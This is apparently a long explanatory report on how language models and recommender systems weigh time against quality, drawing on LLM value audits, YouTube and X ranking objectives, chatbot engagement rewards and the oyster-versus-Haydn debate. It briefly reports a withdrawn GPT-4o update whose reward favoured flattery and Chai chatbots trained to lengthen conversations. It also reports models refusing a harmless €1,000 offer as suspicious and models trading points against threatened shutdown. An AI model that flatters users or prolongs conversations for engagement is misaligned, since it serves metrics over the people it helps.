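|---|---|---|
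| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of longevity in income | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Value of avoiding hardship in income | 0.7 | 1.8 |

If people would give up 1 percent of their income for a slightly longer life, the model's direct answers imply giving up 1.4 percent for the same gain, and its answers after reasoning imply 2.3 percent. Only the second figure differs significantly from the human one. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching the rate at which people trade income for longevity. The researchers suggest that reasoning focuses the model on the most noticeable parts of a story, while this trade-off may depend more on intuition.

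The model's direct answers came closer to people's on whole stories. After adjusting for the details that varied, the researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 basic stories was worth. When they plotted the model's values against people's, the slope was 1.00 for direct answers and 1.28 after reasoning, and neither differed significantly from 1. However, the order of the stories affected the direct answers five times as strongly as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction. Giving the model each respondent's age, family details and attitudes didn't meaningfully improve the match.

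The study published these comparisons without a dollar value for a year of life, and it can't provide a quality weight for health. The model responded more strongly than people to the sentence about good health, but the human response was too noisy to distinguish from zero. The analysis adds the logarithms of income and longevity, which ranks lives the same way as multiplying powers of the two, so it assumes a product form instead of testing one. It covers only lives of 60 to 90 years.

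### The price of an hour's wait

An AI assistant with access to someone's calendar may have to trade that person's time for money. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six older models to decide for a user who has just arrived at a prepaid appointment, has nothing else to do that day, and can get a partial refund by waiting. For a 60-minute wait, the refund at which a model chose to wait half the time ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

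The researchers also measured the price of a worse hour, in which the user waits for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home. The price rose to €2.15 for Gemini and €52.47 for Claude. For five of the six models, the hour spent hungry cost between 3.3 and 10.8 times as much as the ordinary one, so the models differed far less in how much hunger multiplied the price than in the price of an ordinary hour. This ratio is a rough counterpart to a quality weight, although the two scenarios differ in more than hunger. For the sixth model, Mixtral 8x22B, the price fell from €7.95 for the ordinary hour to less than €0.10 for the hour spent hungry.

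Some models also turned down an offer of €1,000 to wait zero minutes. When prompted for an explanation, they often described the offer as suspicious. A price curve for waiting makes little sense if the price jumps when the wait falls to zero, even though people also distrust free money. Asking the models to reason first reduced or removed the problem in most cases.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the models' prices. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Translating the prompt into Dutch raised Claude's price to €29.99. Llama 3.3 accepted €0.96 in English but refused every amount up to €1,000 in Chinese.

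In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer models and changed only the user's country. For each of 193 countries, they offered 49 amounts between $1 and $25 for an hour's delay, and they repeated the experiment with three wordings. The table shows the average amount, in US dollars, at which each model began to accept.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
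|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 15.4 |

A low price means that the assistant would give up an hour of the user's time for little money. Every model set the highest price for users in Europe, and all but Mistral Large 3 set the lowest for users in Africa. Some difference may be reasonable, because a dollar buys more in poorer countries. The averages also don't show how much the wording mattered. Under the third wording, Mistral Large 3's price was $25 in all 193 countries. That was the highest offer, so the true price could be higher.

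DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 gave the most consistent answers across wordings. The values they placed on people's time also followed national income most closely, with income explaining more than 80 percent of the variation between countries. An auditor who checked only for consistency would rate these two models highest and miss the link to income.

He and colleagues tested only a 60-minute delay, so their prices can't show whether two hours cost twice as much as one.

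### Doctors' principles and patients' wishes

Models look much steadier in studies of medical advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. The pipeline that generated the cases also tagged each option by whether it promotes or violates each of four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Physicians then reviewed the cases and revised the tags in 36 percent of them. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once.

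A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases. The physicians disagreed much more with one another, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70 percent of their votes. In three models that the researchers tested further, rewording a case changed fewer than 9 percent of recommendations, compared with 3 percent when they repeated it unchanged and 23 percent when they reversed the values at stake. These results look steadier than the waiting prices, possibly because a choice between two fixed options changes only when the model's preference reverses, while a price also reflects smaller shifts.

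Chandak and colleagues estimated priorities by fitting a logistic model with a weight for each principle, then converting the weights into shares. Autonomy's share was 43.7 percent for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1 and 12.8 percent for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. These low shares put the four models outside the physicians' usual range of variation, while the other eight models were within it. The shares depend heavily on the tags. When the researchers instead used tags that eight physicians assigned in a separate blinded exercise, the top principle changed for six of the twelve models.

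These shares describe principles, not QALY weights, because the tags record neither years nor quality of life. A model that gives beneficence a high weight might recommend Plan A because the patient would feel better or Plan B because the patient would live longer.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, came closer to testing the trade-off by adding statements from patients, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life." Basu gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, presenting each case once with each of 12 statements and once with none, for 104 trials. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5.

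Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible change, although the paper's text puts it at 3 to 7 percent. Statements about quality of life and longevity moved the ratings by about 1.1 points. Without any statement, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, a gap of 1.5 points, so switching models could change the advice more than the patient's statements did.

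A small change isn't always a failure, because a patient who wants more control over decisions may not want more or less aggressive treatment. Basu expected a particular direction for only eight of the 12 statements. For those eight, the ratings moved in the expected direction from 62.5 percent of the time (Gemini 3 Pro) to 100 percent (DeepSeek-R1). GPT-5.2's ratings became slightly less responsive when it was asked to list the patient's values first. This is a pilot study, with two cases, one run of each trial and ratings reported by the models themselves. It measures preferences about treatment on a scale from 1 to 5, which can't show how many years a model would trade for better health.

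### Whether a model has one exchange rate

An audit would be more useful if a model applied the same values everywhere, because the auditor could then measure an exchange rate once and rely on it in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models are moving in this direction. They collected choices from 23 models over 500 outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also assigned gambles a utility closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes. The largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, by naming the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time.

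Some of these experiments used QALYs. In one, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. But a QALY already combines time with quality, so comparing one person's QALYs with another's can't show how a model trades the two. The logarithmic curves also conflict with adding up QALYs. On such a curve, going from 1 QALY to 2 adds as much value as going from 10 to 20, whereas a sum counts the second gain as ten times larger. In choices between $1,000 now and more money later, GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically, meaning that its discount rate fell as the delay grew, which no constant γ can reproduce.

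One objection is that the exchange rates depend on how the question is framed. Under the standard prompt, a model picks the "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and it could read the options as two pieces of news instead of a choice about whom to save. A critic reran some of the experiments with each option also stating who would die, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The paper's lead author replied that other rephrasings had given similar results, but added that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. Tests for cycles can't detect this dependence, because a model's answers can be perfectly consistent with one another under one framing and still imply a different exchange rate from its answers under another.

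Other researchers found little coherence. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty for the model, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned free time. Across 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five showed a coherent one. An auditor should therefore check for a trade-off before calculating a flip point, since only 15 of the 48 combinations had a flip point within the range of intensities tested. These results don't directly contradict the findings about human lives and money, because a developer may well want a model to ignore threats to itself.

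The third objection is that hypothetical choices may not predict behavior, since they have no real consequences. Chandak and colleagues cite three studies in which models' choices contradicted their stated values, which is why ValuePrism examines decisions. But those decisions are hypothetical too, as are the ones about waiting times. An assistant that asks for €5 when answering a one-paragraph question might behave differently after an hour of handling someone's real email and appointments.

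### What an audit can establish

A model's recommendation depends on its predictions as well as its values. A model might recommend Plan A because it gives a low weight to life at quality 0.5, or because it treats Plan B's 20 years as unlikely. An audit of recommendations alone can't distinguish these reasons.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated models' probability estimates in emergency triage from how they weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and then separately for a recommendation. If a missed emergency is c times as bad as an unnecessary referral, referring a patient is right when the probability p satisfies p × c > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + c). At c = 5, the threshold is about 17 percent. The researchers used 1,248 versions of medical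 cases to find the value of c that best explained each model's recommendations, and these values varied widely between models.

They then told the models which value of c to use. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly moved. A builder can use a test like this to check whether stating the intended priorities will correct a model's defaults.

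The same approach could work for Plans A and B, although this is an inference from triage. The auditor would ask the model how long and how well the patient is likely to live under each plan, ask separately for a recommendation, and estimate the weight that connects the two answers. Halving the durations would test for constant proportional trade-off, under which a flip point of 12 healthy years should fall to 6. Offering a duration of zero would catch the kind of error Cedro and colleagues found.

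The auditor should repeat all of this with different wordings, orders and languages, and report the full range of results. If the flip point for 20 years in Plan B's condition moves between 8 and 14 healthy years, the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and Plan B is worth between 8 and 14. Plan A is worth 9, so the auditor can't tell which plan the model's values favor, only that the answer depends on how the patient asks. That is a good reason to state the weights or leave the choice to the patient.

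Even a narrow range would apply only to the model version and settings tested. Abdel Haq and colleagues ran their life stories through several OpenAI models. Compared with people's responses, the weight on longevity relative to income was 5 percent lower for GPT-4o, 31 percent lower for GPT-4.1, and 44 percent higher for GPT-5.4. A hospital that upgraded its model would need to repeat the audit. It would also need to test the model inside the software its patients use, with realistic records and conversations, because none of these studies checked whether a flip point from a questionnaire predicts what a deployed assistant does.

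## Time spent and satisfaction in recommender systems and chatbots

A recommender system decides which videos or posts each person sees, usually by scoring every candidate and showing the highest-scoring ones first. For years, large video services based much of that score on how long people would watch. Some later added a measure of quality, which made their objectives more like the QALY.

### How minutes became the target

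YouTube's early recommendations favored videos that attracted clicks. But in an example from YouTube's own account of its system, someone who clicked on a video labeled as Wimbledon highlights might find only a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The company added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. In a post explaining the change, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they find. In QALY terms, this gives every minute a quality weight of 1. YouTube also told creators that the system valued a video for how much it lengthened the whole viewing session, so the target was closer to a return than to a reward for a single video.

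To pursue this target, engineers needed a way to predict minutes. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system in which one neural network finds candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network learned through weighted logistic regression, a method that Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, call an industry standard. It makes a click classifier predict viewing time in four steps:

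1. Record every time the system shows a video, and whether the person clicked.
2. An ordinary click classifier learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of showings without a click.
3. Count each click as many times as the minutes the person then watched, and count each showing without a click once. The odds become total minutes divided by showings without a click.
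4. If clicks are rare, showings without a click are almost as numerous as all showings. The odds are then close to the average number of minutes watched per showing.

If a video is shown N times and clicked k times, with T minutes watched after each click, the learned odds are ΣT/(N − k), while the true average watch time per showing is ΣT/N. The invented figures below show how close the two values are and which video scores higher.

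| | 8-minute video | 20-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 100 | 100 |
| Clicks | 5 | 3 |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 6 | 12 |
| Learned odds | 30/95 = 0.32 | 36/97 = 0.37 |
| True minutes per showing | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The longer video ranks higher, although fewer people chose it and those who did watched a smaller share of it. The approximation fails when clicks are common. If 50 of the 100 people shown a video watch it for six minutes each, the odds are 300/50, or 6, but the true average is 3. Apps such as TikTok and Kuaishou start each video automatically, so they have no unclicked showings. Zhan and colleagues therefore had to modify the method before testing it on Kuaishou.

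### Why minutes reward length

Zhan and colleagues separate two effects of a video's length. When two videos interest people equally, they spend more time on the longer one, and a good prediction of watch time should include this. But a system that maximizes watch time also shows long videos more often, so it collects more data about them and gives them more weight in training. Over 11 months, Kuaishou's recommendations shifted steadily towards longer videos.

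Their remedy sorts videos into groups of similar length and predicts how a person's viewing time will rank within the group. A predicted rank above 70 percent of viewers might mean 50 seconds for a one-minute clip and five minutes for a ten-minute video. The system converts ranks back into minutes before comparing videos, so the ten-minute video still comes first when both have the same rank. The method removes a bias from the prediction, but the objective still favors longer videos. Kuaishou adopted it because the better predictions increased viewing.

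*Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that YouTube's weighting assumes interest rises in proportion to viewing time. This is the earlier assumption of constant value per unit of time, applied to minutes. Someone who watches a 20-minute repair video isn't necessarily four times as interested as someone who watches a 5-minute one, and may have stayed only because the useful part came at the end.

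YouTube disputes that it pushes long videos. Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery there, attributes the growth of long videos to television viewers who don't want to pick a new video every few minutes, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He may be right, but as PPC Land points out, nobody outside the company can separate viewers' demand from the effects of its product decisions.

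### Valued watchtime

*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube said its focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By 2019 the company had an internal metric called "quality watch time" but was still deciding how it should work. The choice affected more than recommendations, because YouTube used such metrics to guide search results, advertising and payments to creators.

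YouTube has since publicly described a version called valued watchtime. It asks some viewers in a survey to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the minutes watched only if the rating is four or five. Most people never answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would have given. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

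For a video that a person hasn't seen yet, the natural estimate of valued minutes is the number of minutes they would watch multiplied by the chance of a high rating. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person would watch either of two videos to the end. A 30-minute video with a 0.3 chance of a high rating gives 9 expected valued minutes, and a 10-minute video with a 0.8 chance gives 8. The longer video scores higher, even though the person will probably not rate it highly, because it is three times as long and the shorter one is only about 2.7 times as likely to get a high rating.

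This resembles the choice between Plan A and Plan B, but a viewer who chooses the shorter video gets 20 minutes back, whereas a patient who chooses Plan A doesn't get ten spare years to use elsewhere. Three videos like the shorter one would give 24 expected valued minutes in the half hour, compared with 9 for the long one. When the viewing time is fixed, the system should compare value per minute, which here means the chance of a high rating, because scoring each video by its total ignores what else the viewer could do with the time.

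The second difference is the zero point. Valued watchtime, unlike the QALY, has no negative weights, so half an hour that a viewer hated counts the same as half an hour the viewer never spent. If each minute without a high rating instead subtracted a small amount, c, the long video would score 9 − 21c and the short one 8 − 2c. The short one would then win if c were larger than 1/19, or about 0.05. The long video's lead therefore depends on giving disappointing time little or no penalty.

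A builder can also get the multiplication wrong by predicting time and quality separately. Suppose that 30 percent of viewers love the long video and watch all 30 minutes, while the other 70 percent leave after 3 minutes. The average viewing time is 11.1 minutes, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives 3.3 valued minutes. But the true average is still 9, because the people who loved the video are the ones who stayed. The system has to predict time and quality jointly, or it will undervalue videos that divide their audience.

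The star rating leaves out some kinds of quality. Five stars count the same as four, and three count the same as one. Viewers rate a video after watching it, and the peak-end rule suggests they may give little weight to how long it lasted. If someone gives four stars to a 30-minute video that could have made its point in ten minutes, all 30 minutes still count.

Viewers also judge only what a video did for them. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher quoted by Bergen and Shaw, pointed to a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its latest five videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes, because the people watching already agreed with it. YouTube acknowledges that a viewer can be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it lets separate judgments about accuracy and harm override satisfaction. Favoring quality doesn't always reduce viewing time,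 though. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

YouTube does not seem to rank videos by valued watchtime alone. Its help pages for creators list average view duration, average percentage viewed, likes and post-watch surveys among the signals it uses. Average view duration tends to favor long videos, while average percentage viewed tends to favor short ones. In September 2026, Beaupré said that the weight on each signal varies between people, and even for the same person over time. For example, time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may matter more on a phone, where it takes less effort. Because the weights vary, YouTube could not publish a single rate at which it trades time against satisfaction.

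### Unregretted user-seconds

The stated objective of X, formerly Twitter, also sounds like a QALY. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that the goal of its feed was "to maximise unregretted user-seconds", according to Telangana Today's *Elon Musk says X will open its algorithm to public* (2026). Two years earlier, Musk had measured X's growth in plain user-seconds, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion, or about 100 million hours (Robison, 2024, *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*). The word "unregretted" adds a quality term to the old count, but in his statement Musk didn't define regret or explain how X would measure it. The table gives the most natural reading.

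| | QALY | Valued watchtime | Unregretted user-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Up to 1, depending on the condition | 1 for four or five stars, otherwise 0 | 1 unless the user regrets the time |
| Zero | As bad as being dead | Three stars or fewer | Regretted time |
| Negative weights | Yes | No | None implied |
| Who rates | Usually the general public | Viewers, with a model predicting for the rest | Users, by some unstated method |
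| When | While imagining a condition of a stated length | After watching | Afterwards, but how long afterwards is unclear |

On this reading, a dull second counts as much as a delightful one, as long as the user regrets neither. The result also depends on when users are asked. Someone who reads an argument until two in the morning may not regret it until they wake up, and a survey in the feed would have recorded those hours as unregretted.

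### What X's code predicts

X published code for a new version of its feed in January 2026. The system predicted the probabilities of 15 actions for each post and took a weighted sum of them, but the release didn't include the weights, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), updated in May, lists the actions, which include liking, replying, sharing, watching a video and dwelling on a post. The list doesn't include regret, and the closest actions are marking a post as "not interesting", muting or blocking its author, and reporting the post.

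On August 13, X added the weights it uses in production, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, whose Russian title refers to the fact that copying a link carries 40 times the weight of a like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the updated code, counts about sixty predictions and gives some of their weights:

| Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 |
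| Reply | 5 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Whether the person dwells on the post at all | 0 |
| Report | −234 |

X's formula adds time to the other terms instead of multiplying it by quality. A predicted minute of reading adds 0.24, about as much as a 5 percent chance of a reply, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report cancels it. The minute adds the same amount whether the person is likely to enjoy it or resent it, and a given chance of a report subtracts the same amount whether the post takes five seconds or five minutes to read. In an objective that counted unregretted seconds, a higher chance of regret would reduce the value of every second.

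In a simplified example, a person would spend 120 seconds on an infuriating thread, with a 10 percent chance of replying and a 0.05 percent chance of reporting it. The thread's score is 0.48 + 0.5 − 0.12, or 0.86. The same person might spend 10 seconds on a friend's photo, with a 40 percent chance of liking it and a 1 percent chance of replying, which gives a score of 0.29. The thread ranks higher, and its score would be the same even if the person were certain to regret reading it. The real system uses many more terms and then adjusts the total, for instance to avoid showing one author too often.

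The weights are only an indirect guide to what X values because, as JOPR explains, they also compensate for how often people take each action. A rare action needs a large weight to have any influence. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other users did, so the popular interpretation that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong.

X could still pursue unregretted seconds indirectly. It could survey users, compare how much regret different sets of weights produce, and keep the best set. The code has a slot for a survey at position 12 in the feed. X would then be using its stated aim to choose between versions of the system, and that aim wouldn't appear in the ranking code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X lowered the weight on replies from 13.5 in the 2023 system to 5 in August 2026. The weight on likes was 0.5 both times,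 so a reply went from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. This may reflect an effort to reduce regretted arguments, but it may also have other causes, such as a new model whose predictions have a different scale.

Published code has limits as evidence, even when it includes numbers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, back from the finished timeline to the components that produced it. They found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release didn't contain. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release filled an important gap by publishing weights, but outsiders still can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

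### What the feed does to its users

Experiments can reveal effects of X's feed that aren't visible in its code. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their opinions became more conservative on some questions, such as policy priorities and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Users who switched in the other direction showed no comparable change.

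The researchers explain this asymmetry by suggesting that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. This is a problem for any objective that adds up seconds, because what a person saw in one month changed what the next month contained, which violates additive separability. The experiment measured political attitudes, not regret, so it can't show whether the additional engagement was worth having. It also predates X's 2025 and 2026 changes.

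*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025), an earlier audit, compared engagement with what users say they want. The researchers showed Twitter users posts from their own algorithmic feeds and from a chronological version. The algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them, and the hostile ones made them feel worse about their opponents. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility decreased. But this ranking could strengthen echo chambers, because people gave lower ratings to posts from the other side. The data are from early 2023, so the gap between engagement and stated preference may be different on X today.

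### Replacing minutes with return visits

A service can avoid rewarding length by measuring whether people come back instead of how long they stay. Beaupré says YouTube now aims for long-term value to the user, judged by whether people return and feel they got value from the platform. He adds that YouTube doesn't want to assume all time spent is valuable, since a viewer may wait through a whole video for something that never comes.

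In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a more explicit version. They asked people right after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They asked a second group how well the video matched their interests, and a third whether it was worth their time. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers from 18 countries. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

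The researchers then predicted who would come back the next day. A model that used only behavior and background data was right 78 percent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 percent. For people with little history on the platform, adding that answer raised accuracy from 73 to 76 percent. Adding the answer about whether the video was worth their time made no significant difference in either case.

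To use the answers in the feed, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict them for any person and video. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video's ranking score goes up by a fixed amount. Below 0.38, the score goes down, and the reduction grows as the chance falls. Between the two thresholds, the score doesn't change. A five-minute video and a thirty-second one receive the same bonus, so this term doesn't reward length. However, it only adjusts an existing score, which may still reward time spent.

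The results of a 14-day online experiment were positive but small:

| Measure | Change (%) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Rate of skips | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The gain in sessions is about three for every 10,000, and the low end of its margin of error is close to zero. The declines in complaints are much larger and are better evidence that users benefited, since merely strengthening a habit would not obviously reduce complaints.

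Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that what is good for users and what is good for growth can coincide. Their prediction results also support a less comfortable reading. If knowing whether a video was worth someone's time doesn't help predict whether they return, then returning is a poor measure of whether the time was worthwhile. A smoker can predict tomorrow's cigarette quite accurately, and the accuracy says nothing about whether smoking is good for them. The two kinds of answer do tend to agree across types of content, with a reported correlation of 0.63, so the questions overlap. (The paper's confidence interval for this figure, 0.71 to 0.75, doesn't contain it, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.)

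In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much social media use comes from habit. They paid some smartphone users to reduce their social media use temporarily and let others set binding limits for themselves. The paid users continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, as habit formation predicts. People also used the limits, which suggests that they wanted to spend less time than they otherwise would. The economists' model attributes 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but if it is even roughly right, people would have preferred not to make a large share of their return visits.

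A builder could test for this by giving some users an easy way to limit their visits, then checking whether the system's highest-scoring users are also the ones who choose limits. If they rarely chose them, retention would look more like a sign of benefit. The builder could also ask users both whether they expect to come back and whether they want to. The survey at Meta covered only expectations, and a gap between the two answers would be a direct sign of habit.

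### Conversation length as a reward

Chatbot developers have also tried rewarding time. Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbot characters for entertainment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues at Chai trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behavior, such as whether the conversation continued. The chatbot generated several replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

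Conversation length is the chatbot equivalent of YouTube's early watch time, since each additional message counts the same whatever it contains. The reward model scored one reply at a time, but its labels depended on what happened afterwards, so they introduced a preference for longer conversations. In an entertainment app, a longer conversation may well be better. If someone needed help resetting a router, though, the same training would reward vague answers and unnecessary follow-up questions.

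Developers of general-purpose assistants now publicly reject time spent as a goal. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it measures success by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The post says OpenAI also checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. This measures retention instead of duration, so it raises the same question about habit as Meta's survey.

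In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. This is the right distinction, but it is given as an instruction about character, without a way to measure which reason brings a given user back.

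A policy against maximizing time spent does not guarantee that training won't do so indirectly. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had no stated target for conversation length, but its reward included users' thumbs-up ratings. Those ratings can favor flattery, which may also keep people talking. A developer can check for this by tracking how conversation length changes during training, separately for people who want company and people who want a task done. If conversations about fixing routers get longer but no more routers get fixed, the reward is favoring longer conversations.

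### Heavy use and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on whether long conversations with chatbots harm people, leaves the question partly open. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The voice versions initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

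However, participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The study adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule this out, because something else may have changed during the four weeks. The study is stronger evidence about the effects of voice and topic, which the researchers assigned at random.

It is unclear whether heavy use causes loneliness or loneliness causes heavy use, but rewarding conversation time is a problem in either case. If heavy use causes loneliness, the value of conversation time rises at first and then falls, like the value of years in a condition that a patient can endure only for so long, so it would be wrong to give every minute a positive weight. If loneliness causes heavy use, a reward for time still steers the system towards its loneliest users, because they have the most time. Randomly assigning people different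 daily limits would separate the two explanations, and a company that already runs A/B tests on conversation length could run this experiment.

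## What a strong optimiser does with the product, and the safeguards

A reward for time does little harm in a system that can lengthen a conversation by only a few minutes. The danger grows as the system gains more control over duration, because quality is capped at 1 and duration has no upper limit. Eighty years at a quality of 0.95 are worth 76 QALYs, and perfect health throughout would add only 4 more. But 76,000 years at a quality of 0.001 are also worth 76 QALYs, although each of those years counts for less than nine hours of full health. Adding one more such year would make the longer life score higher than the 80-year one.

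A strong optimizer is a system that searches a great many options and picks the one that scores highest. Under the product, 1 percent more time adds as much to the score as 1 percent more quality, so the optimizer keeps extending an outcome as long as each extra 1 percent of time lowers quality by less than 1 percent. If quality halves each time duration quadruples, for example, the score doubles each time, so longer outcomes always score higher. There is a best length only if quality falls faster than duration grows.

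### The oyster and the composer

Philosophers were debating this long before AI. In *The Nature of Existence*, J. M. E. McTaggart held that a much weaker good can surpass any finite good if it lasts long enough. He admitted that many people would choose a million years of brilliant life, followed by annihilation, over any length of an "oyster-like life" that was only slightly good. He thought this choice would be a mistake, because people find it easier to picture a difference in quality than to compare one enormous stretch of time with a far longer one, and because they care too little about events in the remote future, such as their own annihilation.

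Broad, in *Examination of McTaggart's philosophy*, agrees that people make both errors, but he doubts that choosing even fifty brilliant years over a billion years as a moderately happy oyster would be a mistake. One of his objections is that McTaggart's starting principle, that more time is better when quality stays the same, implies nothing about trading quality for time. Value could rise with every added moment and still never pass a limit V, for example by following the formula Vt/(t + b), where b is the time needed to reach half of V.

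Broad also objects that the two lives contain different kinds of good. A human life includes reasoning and reflection, and it has a pattern over time, like an opera, while the oyster's life is like one note on a tin whistle. A sum of yearly rewards can't represent such a pattern because it assumes additive separability, meaning that each year's contribution doesn't depend on the other years. But if two lives never vary and contain the same kinds of good, Broad finds it close to self-evident that a long enough version of the weaker one would be better. He therefore agrees with McTaggart if 0.95 and 0.001 are just two steady intensities of the same goods.

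The best-known version comes from Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul waiting in heaven can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, or that of an oyster whose mild pleasure resembles floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster's life can last as long as the soul likes. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* quotes the passage and argues for the oyster's life in small steps. If Haydn enjoys 100,000 units of well-being a day for 77 years, then 87 years at 95,000 would presumably be better, 150 years at 90,000 better still, and so on. If "better than" is transitive, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's.

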